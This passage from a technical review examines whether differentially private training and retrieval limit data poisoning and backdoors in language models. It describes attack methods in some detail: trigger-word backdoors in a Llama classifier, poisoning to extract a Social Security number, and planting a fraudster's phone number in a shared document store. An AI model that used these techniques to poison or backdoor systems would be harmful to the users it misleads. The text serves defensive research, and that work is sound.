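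The general formula allows for the worst arrangement of a user's records, but DP-SGD picks its batches at random. If a user has ten records and each enters a batch with probability 1%, about 90% of batches contain none of them, 9% contain one and only 0.4% contain two or more. Charles and colleagues used this distribution in the calculation and proved that the result is exact for the algorithm in the worst case. In the settings they tested, ε grew almost in proportion to the number of records per user, whereas it grew exponentially under the general formula.

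Tighter accounting removes slack from the proof, but it can't bound the effect of 100 coordinated records as tightly as the effect of one, because their combined push is still 25 times the noise.

### What the larger unit costs in accuracy

With user-wise training and 1,000 customers, a 1% batch holds about ten customers. If their gradients all align, they sum to 10C, against noise of about 4C. With record-level training, the gradients of 1,000 aligned records sum to 1,000C against the same noise. Group privacy gives about the same ratio of signal to noise as user-wise training, because hiding 100 aligned records takes roughly 100 times as much noise, which puts 1,000C against 400C.

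At the same ε and number of steps, having ten times as many customers makes the signal they agree on about ten times as strong relative to the noise. Drawing more customers per step doesn't help much, because each of them then takes part more often and the noise has to grow roughly in proportion.

User-wise training has an advantage when one customer's records are varied. The average of 100 gradients that point in unrelated directions is only about a tenth as long as each gradient, so the operator can lower the clipping limit and the noise tenfold without clipping the average. This advantage disappears when all of a customer's gradients point the same way. Charles and colleagues conjecture that group privacy then needs no more noise than user-wise training, and they proved a weaker version of that claim.

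Chua and colleagues measured how much model quality is lost when the guarantee covers all of a sender's records. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, which has 125 million weights, on about 240,000 Enron emails. The median sender had two records and the largest had 5,049, so a record-level guarantee would have allowed that one sender more influence than thousands of others combined. The table gives perplexity on new emails, where lower is better. The last row comes from a separate test with ten records per sender.

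| ε for each sender | Group privacy | User-wise DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.28 | 35.08 |
| 1 | 33.50 | 33.36 |
| 3 | 31.01 | 30.98 |
| 8 | 28.51 | 28.32 |
| No privacy | 19.53 | 18.64 |

A sender-level guarantee makes the model's predictions much worse, with little difference between the two methods. At ε = 1, which limits a hostile sender's influence to a factor of 2.7, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 33 equally likely tokens, compared with 19 without privacy. Relaxing ε to 8 recovers about a third of the loss.

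The email set had roughly 18,000 senders. The second set, of book summaries, had only about 180 books, each treated as one unit. User-wise training gave a perplexity of 27.43 at ε = 0.5 and 27.02 at ε = 8, compared with about 24.1 without privacy. The small difference between such different values of ε may mean that the noise kept the model from learning much at either. An assistant with 1,000 customers is closer in size to the book set than to the email set, so it may have the same problem.

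Results look better with more users. Charles and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 350 million weights on news articles and on posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Their largest datasets had hundreds of thousands of users. *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (Ganesh and Charles, 2025), by two members of the team, reports that both methods of private training performed better than the model without fine-tuning.

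Accounts of this work disagree about when user-wise training is better. The paper's abstract says it is significantly better when the privacy requirement is strong or the computing budget is large. Ganesh and Charles also prefer it in most cases, but name stronger privacy as an exception, at least for the news articles. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a later practical guide, agrees with the abstract. It also explains why an operator might still settle for group privacy. User-wise training needs user IDs throughout the data pipeline and a rewritten training step, and when the guide was written, no well-known library for private training offered it ready-made.

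Lowering the cap on records per user discards more data but reduces the noise needed to hide the heaviest contributors. For group privacy, Ganesh and Charles recommend setting the cap at the median number of records per user. On the Enron emails the cap would be two, and the sender with 5,049 would keep only two. In the running example everyone supplies 100 records, so the median rule would remove nothing. A lower cap might not reduce the noise much, since Charles and colleagues found that the cap had almost no effect on noise in a simulation where all users had the same number of records.

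In theory, Asi and Liu's version of user-wise training adds less noise when users' gradients are close together. Chua and colleagues found that, for most settings, the gradients would have to be within a tenth of the clipping limit of one another for this to help, but on both datasets the distance was about equal to the limit. Different customers want different things from a model, so we can't assume their gradients will be close.

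Published values of ε also deserve some suspicion. Charles and colleagues calculated theirs as if each batch were an independent random sample, but in their experiments they shuffled the data and worked through it in order, as most researchers do. They say this is acceptable for comparing algorithms but should not support a privacy claim about real sensitive data. An operator who relies on ε to limit poisoning should draw each batch as an independent random sample, as the proof requires.

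Many researchers still choose a privacy unit smaller than the user. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) uses the individual prompt. A customer who sends 100 prompts then counts as 100 units, so the operator must again multiply ε by 100 to get a guarantee for that customer.

### Retraining on the same customers

Companies rarely fine-tune only once, and each further run on the same data adds to the total ε. If the guarantee is defined per customer, the total grows even when each run uses only new records, because the guarantee also covers the records that customer supplies later.

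Suppose an operator updates the model monthly, starting each time from the previous version, and gives each update ε = 1 per customer. After a year, adding the monthly values gives ε = 12 and a factor of about 163,000. A direct calculation for the bell-curve noise of DP-SGD, with δ at 0.00001, gives ε of roughly 4 and a factor of about 55. The customers still have some protection, but much less than they would infer from the ε = 1 reported each month.

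The operator can avoid most of this by retraining from the original model every month. The twelfth version then depends on the hostile customer's data only through the twelfth run, so the factor of 2.7 still applies to its users. The chance that at least one of the year's versions is harmful is at most the sum of the twelve separate chances, or about 33 times the clean probability plus twelve times δ. This holds even if the attacker studies each version before writing the next batch of poison, because every run uses new noise.

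A fresh start doesn't remove false answers that earlier versions have already put into other customers' training records. It also doesn't help with exposure of private data, because someone who kept all twelve versions could compare them, and the total ε applies again.

Frequent updates leave little privacy budget for each one. Cursor's schedule, with a new version as often as every five hours, would produce up to 144 versions in a 30-day month. If a company on that schedule trained privately and wanted ε = 1 per user for the month, each update could use an ε of only about 0.007 under simple addition, or about 0.07 under careful accounting. The company could raise these limits by using each user's data in only a few updates.

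A vote's guarantee doesn't weaken in the same way, as long as each customer stays in the same shard. If the operator reshuffled customers every month but kept training the old models, one hostile customer could influence up to twelve models in a year and use up a budget that seemed to cover twelve separate attackers.

### Organisations with many accounts

"User-level" privacy protects against any one user, so the guarantee depends on what counts as a user. Chua and colleagues treated each email sender as a user. All the emails came from employees of one corporation, so if the threat were a hostile company rather than a hostile employee, the entire dataset would count as one user's data and private training could learn almost nothing from it.

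Business software has the same ambiguity. A customer company may have 50 employees, each with an account and a separate stream of ratings. With ε = 1 for each account, a single disgruntled employee is limited to a factor of 2.7. If the company itself is hostile, or an intruder takes over its login system, all 50 accounts can act together and the factor becomes e^50, which is too large to be a useful limit. This can happen without the fake accounts that make quotas hard to enforce, because all 50 employees are real and listed in the contract.

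Choosing the company as the unit closes that gap but leaves the operator with fewer units. With 1,000 companies of 50 employees each, the operator has 50,000 units if it counts accounts and 1,000 if it counts companies. By the earlier arithmetic, counting companies makes the signal about 50 times weaker relative to the noise for the same ε and number of steps. An operator could reasonably use the company as the unit for a product sold to businesses, where all of a company's accounts share one contract, one administrator and often one set of instructions. For a consumer app, it could use the individual account. If a product pools both kinds of customer, the operator has to set the unit at the largest party it is unwilling to trust.

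## Whether private training stops poisoning in practice

At ε = 1 per record, the privacy guarantee places almost no limit on the influence of a customer with 100 poisoned records. DP-SGD could still stop real attacks far more often than the guarantee implies. Since 2020, several teams have tested this by poisoning privately trained models. Their results seem to conflict, partly because they attacked different private training methods and measured success against different baselines.

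### Clipping as a defence

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, began by studying gradients rather than privacy. They poisoned small classifiers of clothing photographs and compared the gradients of poisoned and clean images. The poisoned images' gradients were larger and tended to point in different directions. The difference in size grew when they retrained a model that had already learned the clean images, because those images then produced only small gradients.

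DP-SGD shortens long gradients and adds noise that obscures their directions, so Hong and colleagues tried it as a defence. They chose settings that preserved accuracy, without requiring any particular level of privacy. In one successful setting, the noise was 0.01 times the clipping limit, which is too small to give a useful ε. The running example uses noise of four times the limit.

DP-SGD worked well against a single poisoned record. The attacker designed one correctly labelled record to make the model misclassify a chosen test item, and added it to the retraining data. On a set of shopping records, clipping alone reduced the attack success rate from 47% to 9%. On CIFAR-10 photographs, it reduced the rate from 50% to 21% but also reduced the model's accuracy by almost half. A setting with added noise gave about the same protection and reduced accuracy by 15%.

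Clipping alone was much less effective against attacks that used several poisoned records. On the shopping data, the attack still succeeded more than 94% of the time, although the attacker needed 5.4 poisoned records on average instead of 1.1. Clipping limits how much each record can change the weights, but the attacker can compensate by adding records. Strong noise reduced the success rate to 7% and raised the average number of records needed to 27.5, but the model lost three quarters of its accuracy.

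The method failed completely against one attack on overall accuracy, which used 4,320 poisoned images copied from three pictures. Tight clipping increased the relative loss of accuracy from 17.8% to 21.7%. A customer of a shared assistant could easily submit the same record thousands of times unless the operator removes duplicates or limits each customer's records, although Hong and colleagues call the images in this attack unrealistic.

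### A private method that made matters worse

*Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?* (Oprea and Jagielski, 2021) argued that these models' protection did not come from differential privacy itself. The paper tested objective perturbation, which adds noise to the formula that training minimises. As ε grows, this method becomes ordinary training, so any difference between the two comes from privacy.

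The attacker replaced five training records with mislabeled copies of a target item. The experiment covered 100 targets in each of two datasets, one artificial and one of handwritten 3s and 5s from MNIST. A vulnerability score of 0 means that the poisoned private model does as well on the target as an ordinary model trained on clean data, and a score of 1 means that it does as badly as an ordinary poisoned model.

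| Result for the private model | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median vulnerability, artificial data | 4.3 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Median vulnerability, handwritten digits | 27.3 | 16.5 | 9.2 |
| Accuracy, handwritten digits | 91.4% | 94.9% | 97.2% |

Every median is above 1, and the scores get worse as privacy gets stronger. But a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the poison had a large effect. If poisoning raises an ordinary model's error on some digit from 0.01 to 0.03, then a private model whose error is 0.30 with or without the poison scores 14.5.

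An operator can therefore use the score to judge whether switching from ordinary to private training would help. The theorem of Ma and colleagues compares a private model trained on clean data with a private model trained on poisoned data. Oprea and Jagielski point out that their findings don't contradict the theorem because the two comparisons are different. A private model can be barely affected by poisoning and still be a worse choice than a poisoned ordinary model.

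They then tried clipping without noise on the digits. At the three looser of four clipping limits, the clipped model resisted poisoning better than the ordinarily trained model for 45%, 60% and 50% of the targets. At the tightest limit, accuracy fell from 95.7% to 88.0% and the median vulnerability was 5.7. They concluded that Hong and colleagues' successes probably came from clipping.

This conclusion is only partly justified. Objective perturbation doesn't clip gradients, so the experiment shows that a privacy guarantee alone doesn't necessarily protect a model well against poisoning. It doesn't show that the noise in DP-SGD is useless, because neither experiment combined clipping with noise. In the earlier tests with several poisoned records, clipping alone barely changed the attack's success rate, which fell sharply only with noise.

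### Backdoors in image classifiers

In *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023) compared four private methods on the same backdoor. They put a small patch on half the training images of one class and labelled those images as another class. In CIFAR-10, this was about 2,500 of the 50,000 images. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 98% of the time, and the classifier was 91.2% accurate on clean images.

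Besides DP-SGD, they tested PATE, which trains many "teacher" models on separate portions of the data. A "student" model then learns from the teachers' noisy votes on public examples. The other two methods, ALIBI and LP-2ST, protect only the labels. Their guarantees cover a change to one record's label, so they don't apply to this attacker, who also changed the image.

With the full attack, more noise in DP-SGD generally reduced both the attack's success and the model's accuracy. The clipping limit, optimiser and learning rate also mattered a lot, which Razmi and colleagues think explains the disagreement among earlier studies. One slow-learning configuration with heavy noise and tight clipping was unusually vulnerable. The researchers suspect the model could hardly learn ordinary images but still learned the patch because the patch was striking and always looked the same.

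Weaker attacks were much easier to stop. When the attacker poisoned at most 10% of the class, or about 500 images, DP-SGD and both label-private methods blocked the backdoor at ε = 1, but accuracy fell by about 10%. Razmi and colleagues also looked for the largest ε at which the 10% attack succeeded no more than 1% of the time. For DP-SGD, this was ε = 2, with an accuracy of 88.7%.

At ε = 2, the theorem allows 500 poisoned records to multiply the probability of a harmful result by up to e^1000, so it rules out nothing. The defence therefore worked against far more poisoned records than the theorem can usefully cover. The theorem has to hold for the most effective records possible, whereas these images carried a simple patch designed for ordinary training. Jagielski and colleagues have shown that poisoning attacks can be designed for DP-SGD, so a defence that stops a simple patch may not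 stop an attacker who knows about the clipping.

PATE gave the best combination of accuracy and resistance to poisoning when Razmi and colleagues removed its noise, which also removed its privacy guarantee. A threshold that discarded examples on which too few teachers agreed helped most. The result favours splitting the data and voting, with or without differential privacy.

### A backdoor in a three-billion-parameter model

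These early tests mostly used small models and images. *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to text classifiers. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) presents a software library for testing how a defence against one kind of attack affects other risks. The latest version of the paper tests DP-SGD against a backdoor in a much larger language model, Meta's open Llama-3.2-3B, which has three billion weights.

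They fine-tuned the model with LoRA on 67,349 records to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In each poisoned record, they inserted a trigger, the meaningless word "cf", at a random position and changed the label to the one the attacker wanted. They repeated every configuration five times. The table gives the attack success rate, which is how often the model gave the attacker's label to reviews containing the trigger.

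| Poisoned records | No defence | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | almost 100% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Private training suppressed the backdoor with 67 poisoned records, partly suppressed it with 673, and had practically no effect with 3,367. A model trained on clean data without privacy was 95.8% accurate. With 67 poisoned records, private training gave an accuracy of 94.2% at ε = 8 and 90.1% at ε = 1, which is 1.5 and 5.7 percentage points lower. The largest drop was 7.6 points, at ε = 1 with 3,367 poisoned records, where the defence was practically ineffective.

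Waheed and colleagues say that this pattern follows the group-privacy bound. The two agree in outline, since protection weakens as the number of poisoned records grows, but the bound is far too loose to explain the results. For 67 records, it allows a factor of about 10^29 at ε = 1, where the attack failed. The factor it allows at ε = 8 is more than 10^200 times larger, yet ε = 8 worked almost as well as ε = 1.

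Clipping may account for much of the similarity, but Waheed and colleagues did not test clipping without noise. Another likely reason is that the gradients of real poisoned records don't all point in the same direction. The running example has a similar ε (1.26), and 67 poisoned records there would outweigh the noise about 17 to 1 if they all pushed the weights in exactly the same direction. In practice, part of each record's gradient comes from the rest of the review, and clean reviews with similar wording push the weights the other way.

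The result is encouraging for an operator facing a customer with 100 poisoned records. But the model in the experiment only had to choose between two labels, which is much simpler than writing an answer, so the result doesn't show how many records it would take to plant a false telephone number under DP-SGD. Waheed and colleagues also varied the number of poisoned records while keeping the dataset size fixed, so they can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned records from the effect of their share of the dataset.

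A simple filter, ONION, did better against this trigger. It deletes words that are unlikely in context according to a language model, both from the training data and from users' prompts. It kept the attack's success rate at about 7% to 8% with anywhere from 67 to 3,367 poisoned records, but lowered accuracy by roughly two points. However, "cf" is especially easy for such a filter to catch, and the filter would probably miss a trigger like the name of a real printer.

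### Harm to rare cases

Private training has another weakness, which overall accuracy tends to hide. Privately trained models often get wrong the same records that poisoning harms most easily. Oprea and Jagielski measured both effects on 100 items and found that the correlation between poisoning damage and accuracy under private training was −0.96 on the artificial data and −0.83 on the digits.

This is probably because few other records support the right answer in these cases. If only three honest records explain how to fix a rare printer fault, a handful of poisoned ones can outnumber them, and the noise in DP-SGD may hide the honest records even without an attack. Answers to common questions are affected less because hundreds of honest records reinforce one another.

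Oprea and Jagielski call this kind of damage "friendly fire", meaning harm that the defence does outside the attacker's target or when there is no attack. With objective perturbation at ε = 0.5, the typical digit had a 37% chance of a noticeable increase in error, compared with 19% at ε = 2. Clipping without noise caused much less friendly fire. An operator should therefore check accuracy on unusual questions separately, because average accuracy can look good while accuracy on unusual questions falls.

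In the language-model test, poisoning also reduced ordinary accuracy more when training was private. As the number of poisoned records rose from 6 to 3,367, accuracy fell from 90.3% to 88.1% at ε = 1 but stayed at about 96% without a defence. Presumably the undefended model could learn the trigger as a separate rule and still classify normal reviews correctly, while the noise in private training made this harder.

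### Extracting a secret despite the noise

A newer attack seems to threaten the differential privacy guarantee itself. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026), Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues claim that differential privacy as currently deployed does not stop their attack from exposing secrets the attacker has never seen. The attack builds on *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the idea of poisoning a model so that it reveals other people's training data. The new attack exposes data and does not change the model's answers, but differential privacy limits both harms through the same inequality, so a real exception would undermine both limits.

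Suppose one training record reads "SSN number for Alice is", followed by her nine-digit US Social Security number. An attacker who knows the wording but not the number adds 100 records with the same opening and random numbers, and arranges for training to raise the model's loss, or error, on them. Training on Alice's record lowers the loss on the true number. As a result, the model's loss dips sharply at that number and is high all around it.

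Al Mamun and colleagues tried this in two main ways. In one, the attacker rewrites the loss function so that training raises the loss on the false numbers. In the other, the attacker only supplies records, each starting with a string of text computed to make ordinary training have a similar effect. Without private training, the data-only attack made the models give the true number a probability above one half for 54% to 100% of the 100 secrets tested, depending on the model.

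At every noise level tested, DP-SGD stopped the model from writing out the secret. Al Mamun and colleagues then searched for a dip in the model's loss at the secret number. They changed a few digits of each number in a list of candidates and measured how much the loss rose. The true number should show the largest rise. This search requires the model's loss on texts the attacker chooses, which an assistant that returns only text doesn't directly provide.

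They tested the search against DP-SGD on one secret in GPT-2 small, using the version of the attack that rewrites the loss function.

| Noise, as a multiple of the clipping limit | ε | Loss on new text | Rank of the true number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 10 | 4.81 | Top 100 |
| 0.25 | 100 | 4.01 | Top 100 |
| 0.16 | 500 | 3.76 | Top 50 |
| 0.01 | Infinite | 3.20 | Top 5 |
| 0.001 | Infinite | 1.90 | First |
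| 0.0001 | Infinite | 0.71 | First |

The true number came first only when ε was infinite, meaning the training run had no privacy guarantee, so the attack doesn't contradict the theorem. It shows that DP-SGD doesn't protect anyone if the operator sets the noise almost to zero.

At ε = 10 the guarantee still gives meaningful protection to a secret of this kind. If all billion nine-digit numbers are equally likely, an attacker's single guess has a probability of at most e^10 / 10^9, or about 1 in 45,000, of being right, ignoring δ. A list of 100 guesses would contain the true number at most about 0.2% of the time. Poisoning can't raise this limit, because it comes from comparing training with and without Alice's record, with the same poisoned records in both cases.

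The top-100 result at ε = 10 is probably due to a much shorter list of candidates. The true number scored below the average for the false ones at that setting, so the search had not really found it. At ε = 500, it scored only slightly above average.

The attacker in this test also had more power than a customer, because they could rewrite the loss function. That changes the training program, and the poisoning bound covers only changes to the data, so it doesn't limit how far such an attacker can change the model's answers, however small ε is. The guarantee for Alice's record can still hold if the program still clips that record's gradient and adds enough noise. The choice of privacy unit doesn't explain the result if her number appears in only one record. If it appeared in 50, the operator would have to multiply ε by 50 to cover them all.

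Al Mamun and colleagues also argue that enough noise to stop the search would make the model useless. In their test, the poisoned model at ε = 10 was nearly useless, with a perplexity of about 120, compared with about 2 (a loss of 0.68) for the unpoisoned baseline. But private fine-tuning isn't always this damaging. The Llama model, which labelled film reviews, lost only 1.5 points of accuracy at ε = 8 with 67 poisoned records. Labelling reviews is easier than predicting text, so an operator can't use either result to predict how much private training would degrade a different product.

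### The current cost of record-level privacy

*DP-SelFT* (Sha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the gap in quality between private and ordinary fine-tuning of language models as still "substantial", even with LoRA. Fine-tuning only some of the layers can narrow the gap, because the noise added for privacy then disturbs less of what the model learned in pretraining. But the layers are hard to choose, since each use of the private data uses up some of the privacy budget.

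The method first creates artificial training examples under differential privacy. It then fine-tunes different sets of layers on those examples and tests each result. During these trials, it disturbs the weights in the most damaging way it can find, by about as much as the noise added in private training will. The trials add nothing to ε because of the post-processing rule. The method then chooses the layers that still perform well and fine-tunes them privately on the real data.

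Sha and colleagues tested four models on sentiment, inference and paraphrase tasks. At ε = 5, the average accuracy of OPT-350M, which has 350 million weights, rose from 65.0% to 67.3%. This gain is useful, but the model still gets about a third of the answers wrong on tasks with only two or three possible labels, so its practical value is limited.

An ε of 5 also provides very little proven protection against poisoning. Suppose an assistant trained on clean data would give out a particular fraudster's number with a probability of one in ten billion, and δ is 0.00001. Two poisoned records raise the limit on that probability to about 0.15%, and three raise it to about 22%. With four, the limit exceeds 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

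Protecting against the hostile customer's 100 records requires an ε of about 0.023, which is more than 200 times smaller than 5. Extending the guarantee to everything a customer supplies is similarly demanding. Waheed and colleagues did not test any ε below 1, and at ε = 1 accuracy had already fallen by more than five points.

Operators who can't use such a small ε may still want DP-SGD for the protection seen in experiments. They would have to measure that protection on their own model, using attacks designed to get past clipping and several different numbers of poisoned records. Testing only one number can be misleading. In the Llama test, DP-SGD looked like a nearly complete defence against 67 poisoned records but worthless against 3,367.

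## Whether a training guarantee covers prompts, context and retrieval

In the experiments on private training, every poisoned record was in the training data. A hostile customer can also influence other users through the document store, the shared memory or a shared thread, without changing the weights. Training guarantees don't limit this influence, however small ε is, though this conclusion rests on argument rather than experiment.

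### Training and answering as two steps

Training uses the data D and some randomness to produce weights θ. The model then uses θ to generate text from a question x and the rest of the context, c.

Private training limits how much the distribution of θ can change when k records change. The post-processing rule extends that limit to anything computed from θ without looking at D again. With x and c fixed, answering is exactly such a computation. Let θ come from clean data and θ′ from poisoned data. Ignoring δ, every set S of harmful answers then satisfies

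Pr[answer(θ′, x, c) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[answer(θ, x, c) ∈ S]

The same c appears on both sides. It may depend on the model, because many assistants write their own search queries, so θ affects which passages they find. The rule still applies, as long as the poisoner wrote nothing in the store.

Suppose the poisoner writes a passage that changes the context from c to c′. Users want to know how much worse off they are than with clean weights and a clean context. The inequality requires the same context on both sides, so it doesn't measure this difference. With c′ on both sides, the right-hand side contains the probability that a cleanly trained model gives the harmful answer after reading the poisoned passage. If that probability is 90%, the limit is at least 90% even when ε is tiny.

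The question x can also contain poisoned text, because the victim who types it may paste in an email or a web page that the hostile party wrote.

### A model with ε = 0 that repeats a false passage

If a company licenses a model and never trains it on customers' data, the weights are the same whatever the customers' records contain. The training guarantee is then the strongest possible, with ε and δ both zero for any number of records.

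The assistant answers from the shared document store. The hostile customer adds one passage that gives a fraudster's number as the new support line. When someone asks for the support line, the assistant retrieves the passage and repeats the number. The probability of that answer has risen from practically zero to nearly one. A vote across 50 models would fail in the same way if all of them were given the passage, and so would separate adapters.

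Research on retrieval takes this situation for granted. Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, define poisoning of a retrieval system as adding documents that the system then retrieves for a chosen question, and they note that the attacker doesn't have to modify the search component or the language model. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the usual name for answering from retrieved passages.)

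An operator may get some help from training a model to rely less on passages that contradict each other, but differential privacy doesn't have this effect. The noise in DP-SGD limits what the model learns from each training record, not how much the trained model relies on the text it is given. A model that relied on none of that text would also be useless for retrieval, which is meant to let documents change the answer.

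### Why noise in the search is not enough

Arzanipour and colleagues discuss protecting the documents' privacy by adding noise to the search. The system scores every document for relevance, adds random noise to each score and passes the highest-scoring documents to the language model. They argue that the answer is then private by the post-processing rule, because the model only processes what the search returned.

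That argument has a gap because the model reads the full text of the chosen documents, not just a private list of their positions. Suppose the search returns a certain document with probability q. Deleting that document from the store reduces the probability of returning its text to zero. Differential privacy then requires q ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ, so δ must be at least q. For a document that the search returns half the time, δ is at least 0.5, which is too large to give useful protection.

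Noise could keep the positions of the retrieved documents private if a document were replaced with another rather than removed. But opening the documents at those positions reads the data again, so the post-processing rule doesn't cover that step. Once the search has picked a poisoned passage, this scheme doesn't limit how the passage affects the answer.

### Making the whole answering procedure private

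To extend the guarantee, an operator has to treat the document store as the dataset and the whole procedure, from search to final text, as the private algorithm. Neighbouring datasets are then two stores that differ in one document. The poisoning bound still applies, but k is the number of passages instead of training records.

Researchers developed the approach for in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from worked examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. Wu, Panda and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning for Large Language Models*, divide the examples into separate groups, ask the model the question once with each group, and add noise when combining the answers. When the task is to choose a label, they count the votes for each label, add noise to each count and return the label with the highest result. As with sharded training data,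 changing one example can change only one vote.

Whole sentences rarely match, so Wu and colleagues tried two main methods for free text. One counts how many answers contain each word, privately selects the most frequent words and asks the model to write an answer using them. The other turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages the embeddings with noise and returns the candidate sentence closest to that average. The model writes these candidates without seeing any examples, so the answer can't include a telephone number that appears only in a poisoned example, but it also can't include a correct fact that appears only in the examples. That probably explains part of why the embedding method did worse on questions about documents. At ε = 1, it scored 37.8 on a measure of word overlap with the right answer, while the keyword method scored 59.9.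 The score without examples was 19.1.

*Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy* (Koga, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies differential privacy to retrieval. The system fetches, say, 50 passages and gives one each to 50 copies of the model, which vote on every token of the answer. A noisy selection then picks a popular token. Each token uses up privacy budget, so the simplest version could run out early. In one illustration, it writes "The Great Gatsby is a" and stops before "novel".

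The improved version first checks whether enough of the copies produce the same token the model would write without any passages. If they do, it uses that token and saves the privacy budget for tokens that depend on the documents. A budget of ε = 10 per answer, with 2 spent on each such token, is enough for about five of them. On trivia questions, a model with 1.3 billion weights answered 57% correctly at ε = 10 with the improved version and 49% with the simpler one. Once ε reached 10, the improved version mostly did better than answering without documents.

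*Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the keyword method with 80 retrieved documents. For one three-billion-weight model, the F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, rose from 21.67 without documents to 25.18 with the method at ε = 8. At ε = 1, the method was generally no better than using no documents.

Its selection rule also limits poisoning in a way that ε doesn't measure. The system releases the top words only if a noisy test indicates that the last word on the list appears in at least three more answers than the next word down. A number that occurs in only one or two of the 80 answers can't meet this condition, so the system releases it only if the test makes an error, which has a probability of at most δ, or one in 10,000. If the list doesn't pass the test, the model answers without any documents.

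That rule also excludes correct information when only one or two documents contain it. Koga and colleagues left out questions with fewer than 20 relevant documents because replacing one of a few documents would change the answer too much. In a company's help centre, a single article may be the only source for the refund deadline, and a private procedure must largely ignore it.

### What ε covers in each method

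The ε reported for Wu and colleagues' system covers a whole batch of questions, while the values for Koga's and Tang's each cover one answer. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different team, set out in *Private-RAG* to answer many questions under one total ε. When they ran Koga's method on 100 questions, the ε values had to add up to more than 1,000 for the answers to be useful.

One solution gives each document its own privacy budget. The system uses some of that budget only when the document is relevant enough to a question to be retrieved, and it leaves the document out of later searches once the budget is gone. This greatly reduces the total budget needed, because most documents matter to only one or two questions in the standard test sets. The system answered 100 questions at a total ε of about 10 and usually did better than the same model without documents. In the main tests, each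 document could be used for only one question.

| Method | What ε covers | Reported result | Most that one poisoned item can multiply the risk in one answer, ignoring δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, news topics | 10,000 answers | 75.5% correct at ε = 1, against 52.6% without examples | 2.7 |
| Koga and colleagues, trivia | One answer | 57% correct at ε = 10 | 22,000 |
| Tang and colleagues, search questions | One answer | F1 of 25.2 at ε = 8, against 21.7 without documents | 2,980 |
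| *Private-RAG*, several question sets | 100 answers | Usually better than no documents at ε = 10 | 22,000 |

Even a factor of 22,000 limits what one poisoned passage can do at ε = 10. If the assistant would otherwise give a particular fraudster's number with a probability of one in ten billion, the passage can raise that to at most about two in a million, plus δ. Koga and colleagues set δ at one in 10,000, so the limit is about 0.01%. With two poisoned passages, the limit exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The vote is probably much harder to change than this limit implies, since two passages can affect only two of the 50 copies. Methods that certify retrieval count such votes directly.

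All these values also assume that an attacker controls one document. *RAG with Differential Privacy* (2024) makes this assumption explicit by treating each document as relating to one individual. As in training, a customer who writes ten passages counts as ten units.

### Tests of privacy and tests of poisoning

Most of this research measures privacy, not resistance to poisoning. Koga and colleagues tested their system with membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a particular document is in the store. At ε = 10, the attack did no better than chance. *Private-RAG* reports a similar result for an attacker who asks 30 tailored questions about each document. *Public Data Assisted Differentially Private In-Context Learning* (2025) also aims to prevent an attacker from inferring that an example is present.

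Newer methods also concentrate on reducing privacy loss. *Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that the privacy loss of earlier methods grows with the number of tokens, which is a serious problem when one image takes hundreds. Its method adds noise to the model's internal activations instead.

Surveys also treat leakage and poisoning as separate problems. In *SoK*, Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) reviewed 72 papers on privacy in retrieval systems. They class poisoning as manipulation rather than leakage and describe it only briefly. Arzanipour and colleagues recommend differential privacy against membership inference and filtering against poisoning.

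The same inequality limits both leakage and poisoning, so the mathematics doesn't require treating them separately. But researchers appear not to have tested private retrieval against poisoned passages, so an operator can judge its resistance only from the bound and the design of the vote. Success against membership inference is weak evidence of that resistance, because a system that in ordinary use hides whether a passage is present can still be swayed by several passages written to change the vote.

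### One answer and many answers

The two harms also add up differently over time. Someone trying to learn about a document can combine many answers. If each answer has ε = 0.1, the total ε for 1,000 answers is 100 under simple addition, which is too large to protect anything. A person who asks one question and receives a fraudster's number is harmed by that one answer, so the limit on the risk depends only on that answer's ε.

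Suppose a clean system gives a wrong answer once in 10,000 questions, and an attacker plants three passages. At ε = 0.1 per answer, the attacker can multiply the chance of a wrong answer to each question by at most e^0.3, or about 1.35, before the δ term is added. Expected values add even if the answers are not independent, so the expected number of wrong answers in 1,000 questions rises from 0.1 to at most 0.135, plus the δ terms. If δ is one in 10,000, those terms total about 0.33, which is more than the rest of the bound.

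In Wu and colleagues' news experiment, a total ε of 1 covers 10,000 answers, each of which used about 40 of 8,000 examples. Applied to that total, the bound for 100 poisoned examples allows the risk to grow by a factor of e^100. But a rough calculation from those settings, with a δ of one in 100,000 for each answer, puts the ε of a single answer near 0.02. At that ε, 100 poisoned examples can multiply the risk in one answer by at most about 7, plus about 0.3% for δ. For a fixed total, planning for more questions means adding more noise to each answer, which tightens the limit on poisoning but makes the answers less useful.

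A private answering procedure also draws new noise for every question, so an unlucky draw affects one person, not everyone as in private training.

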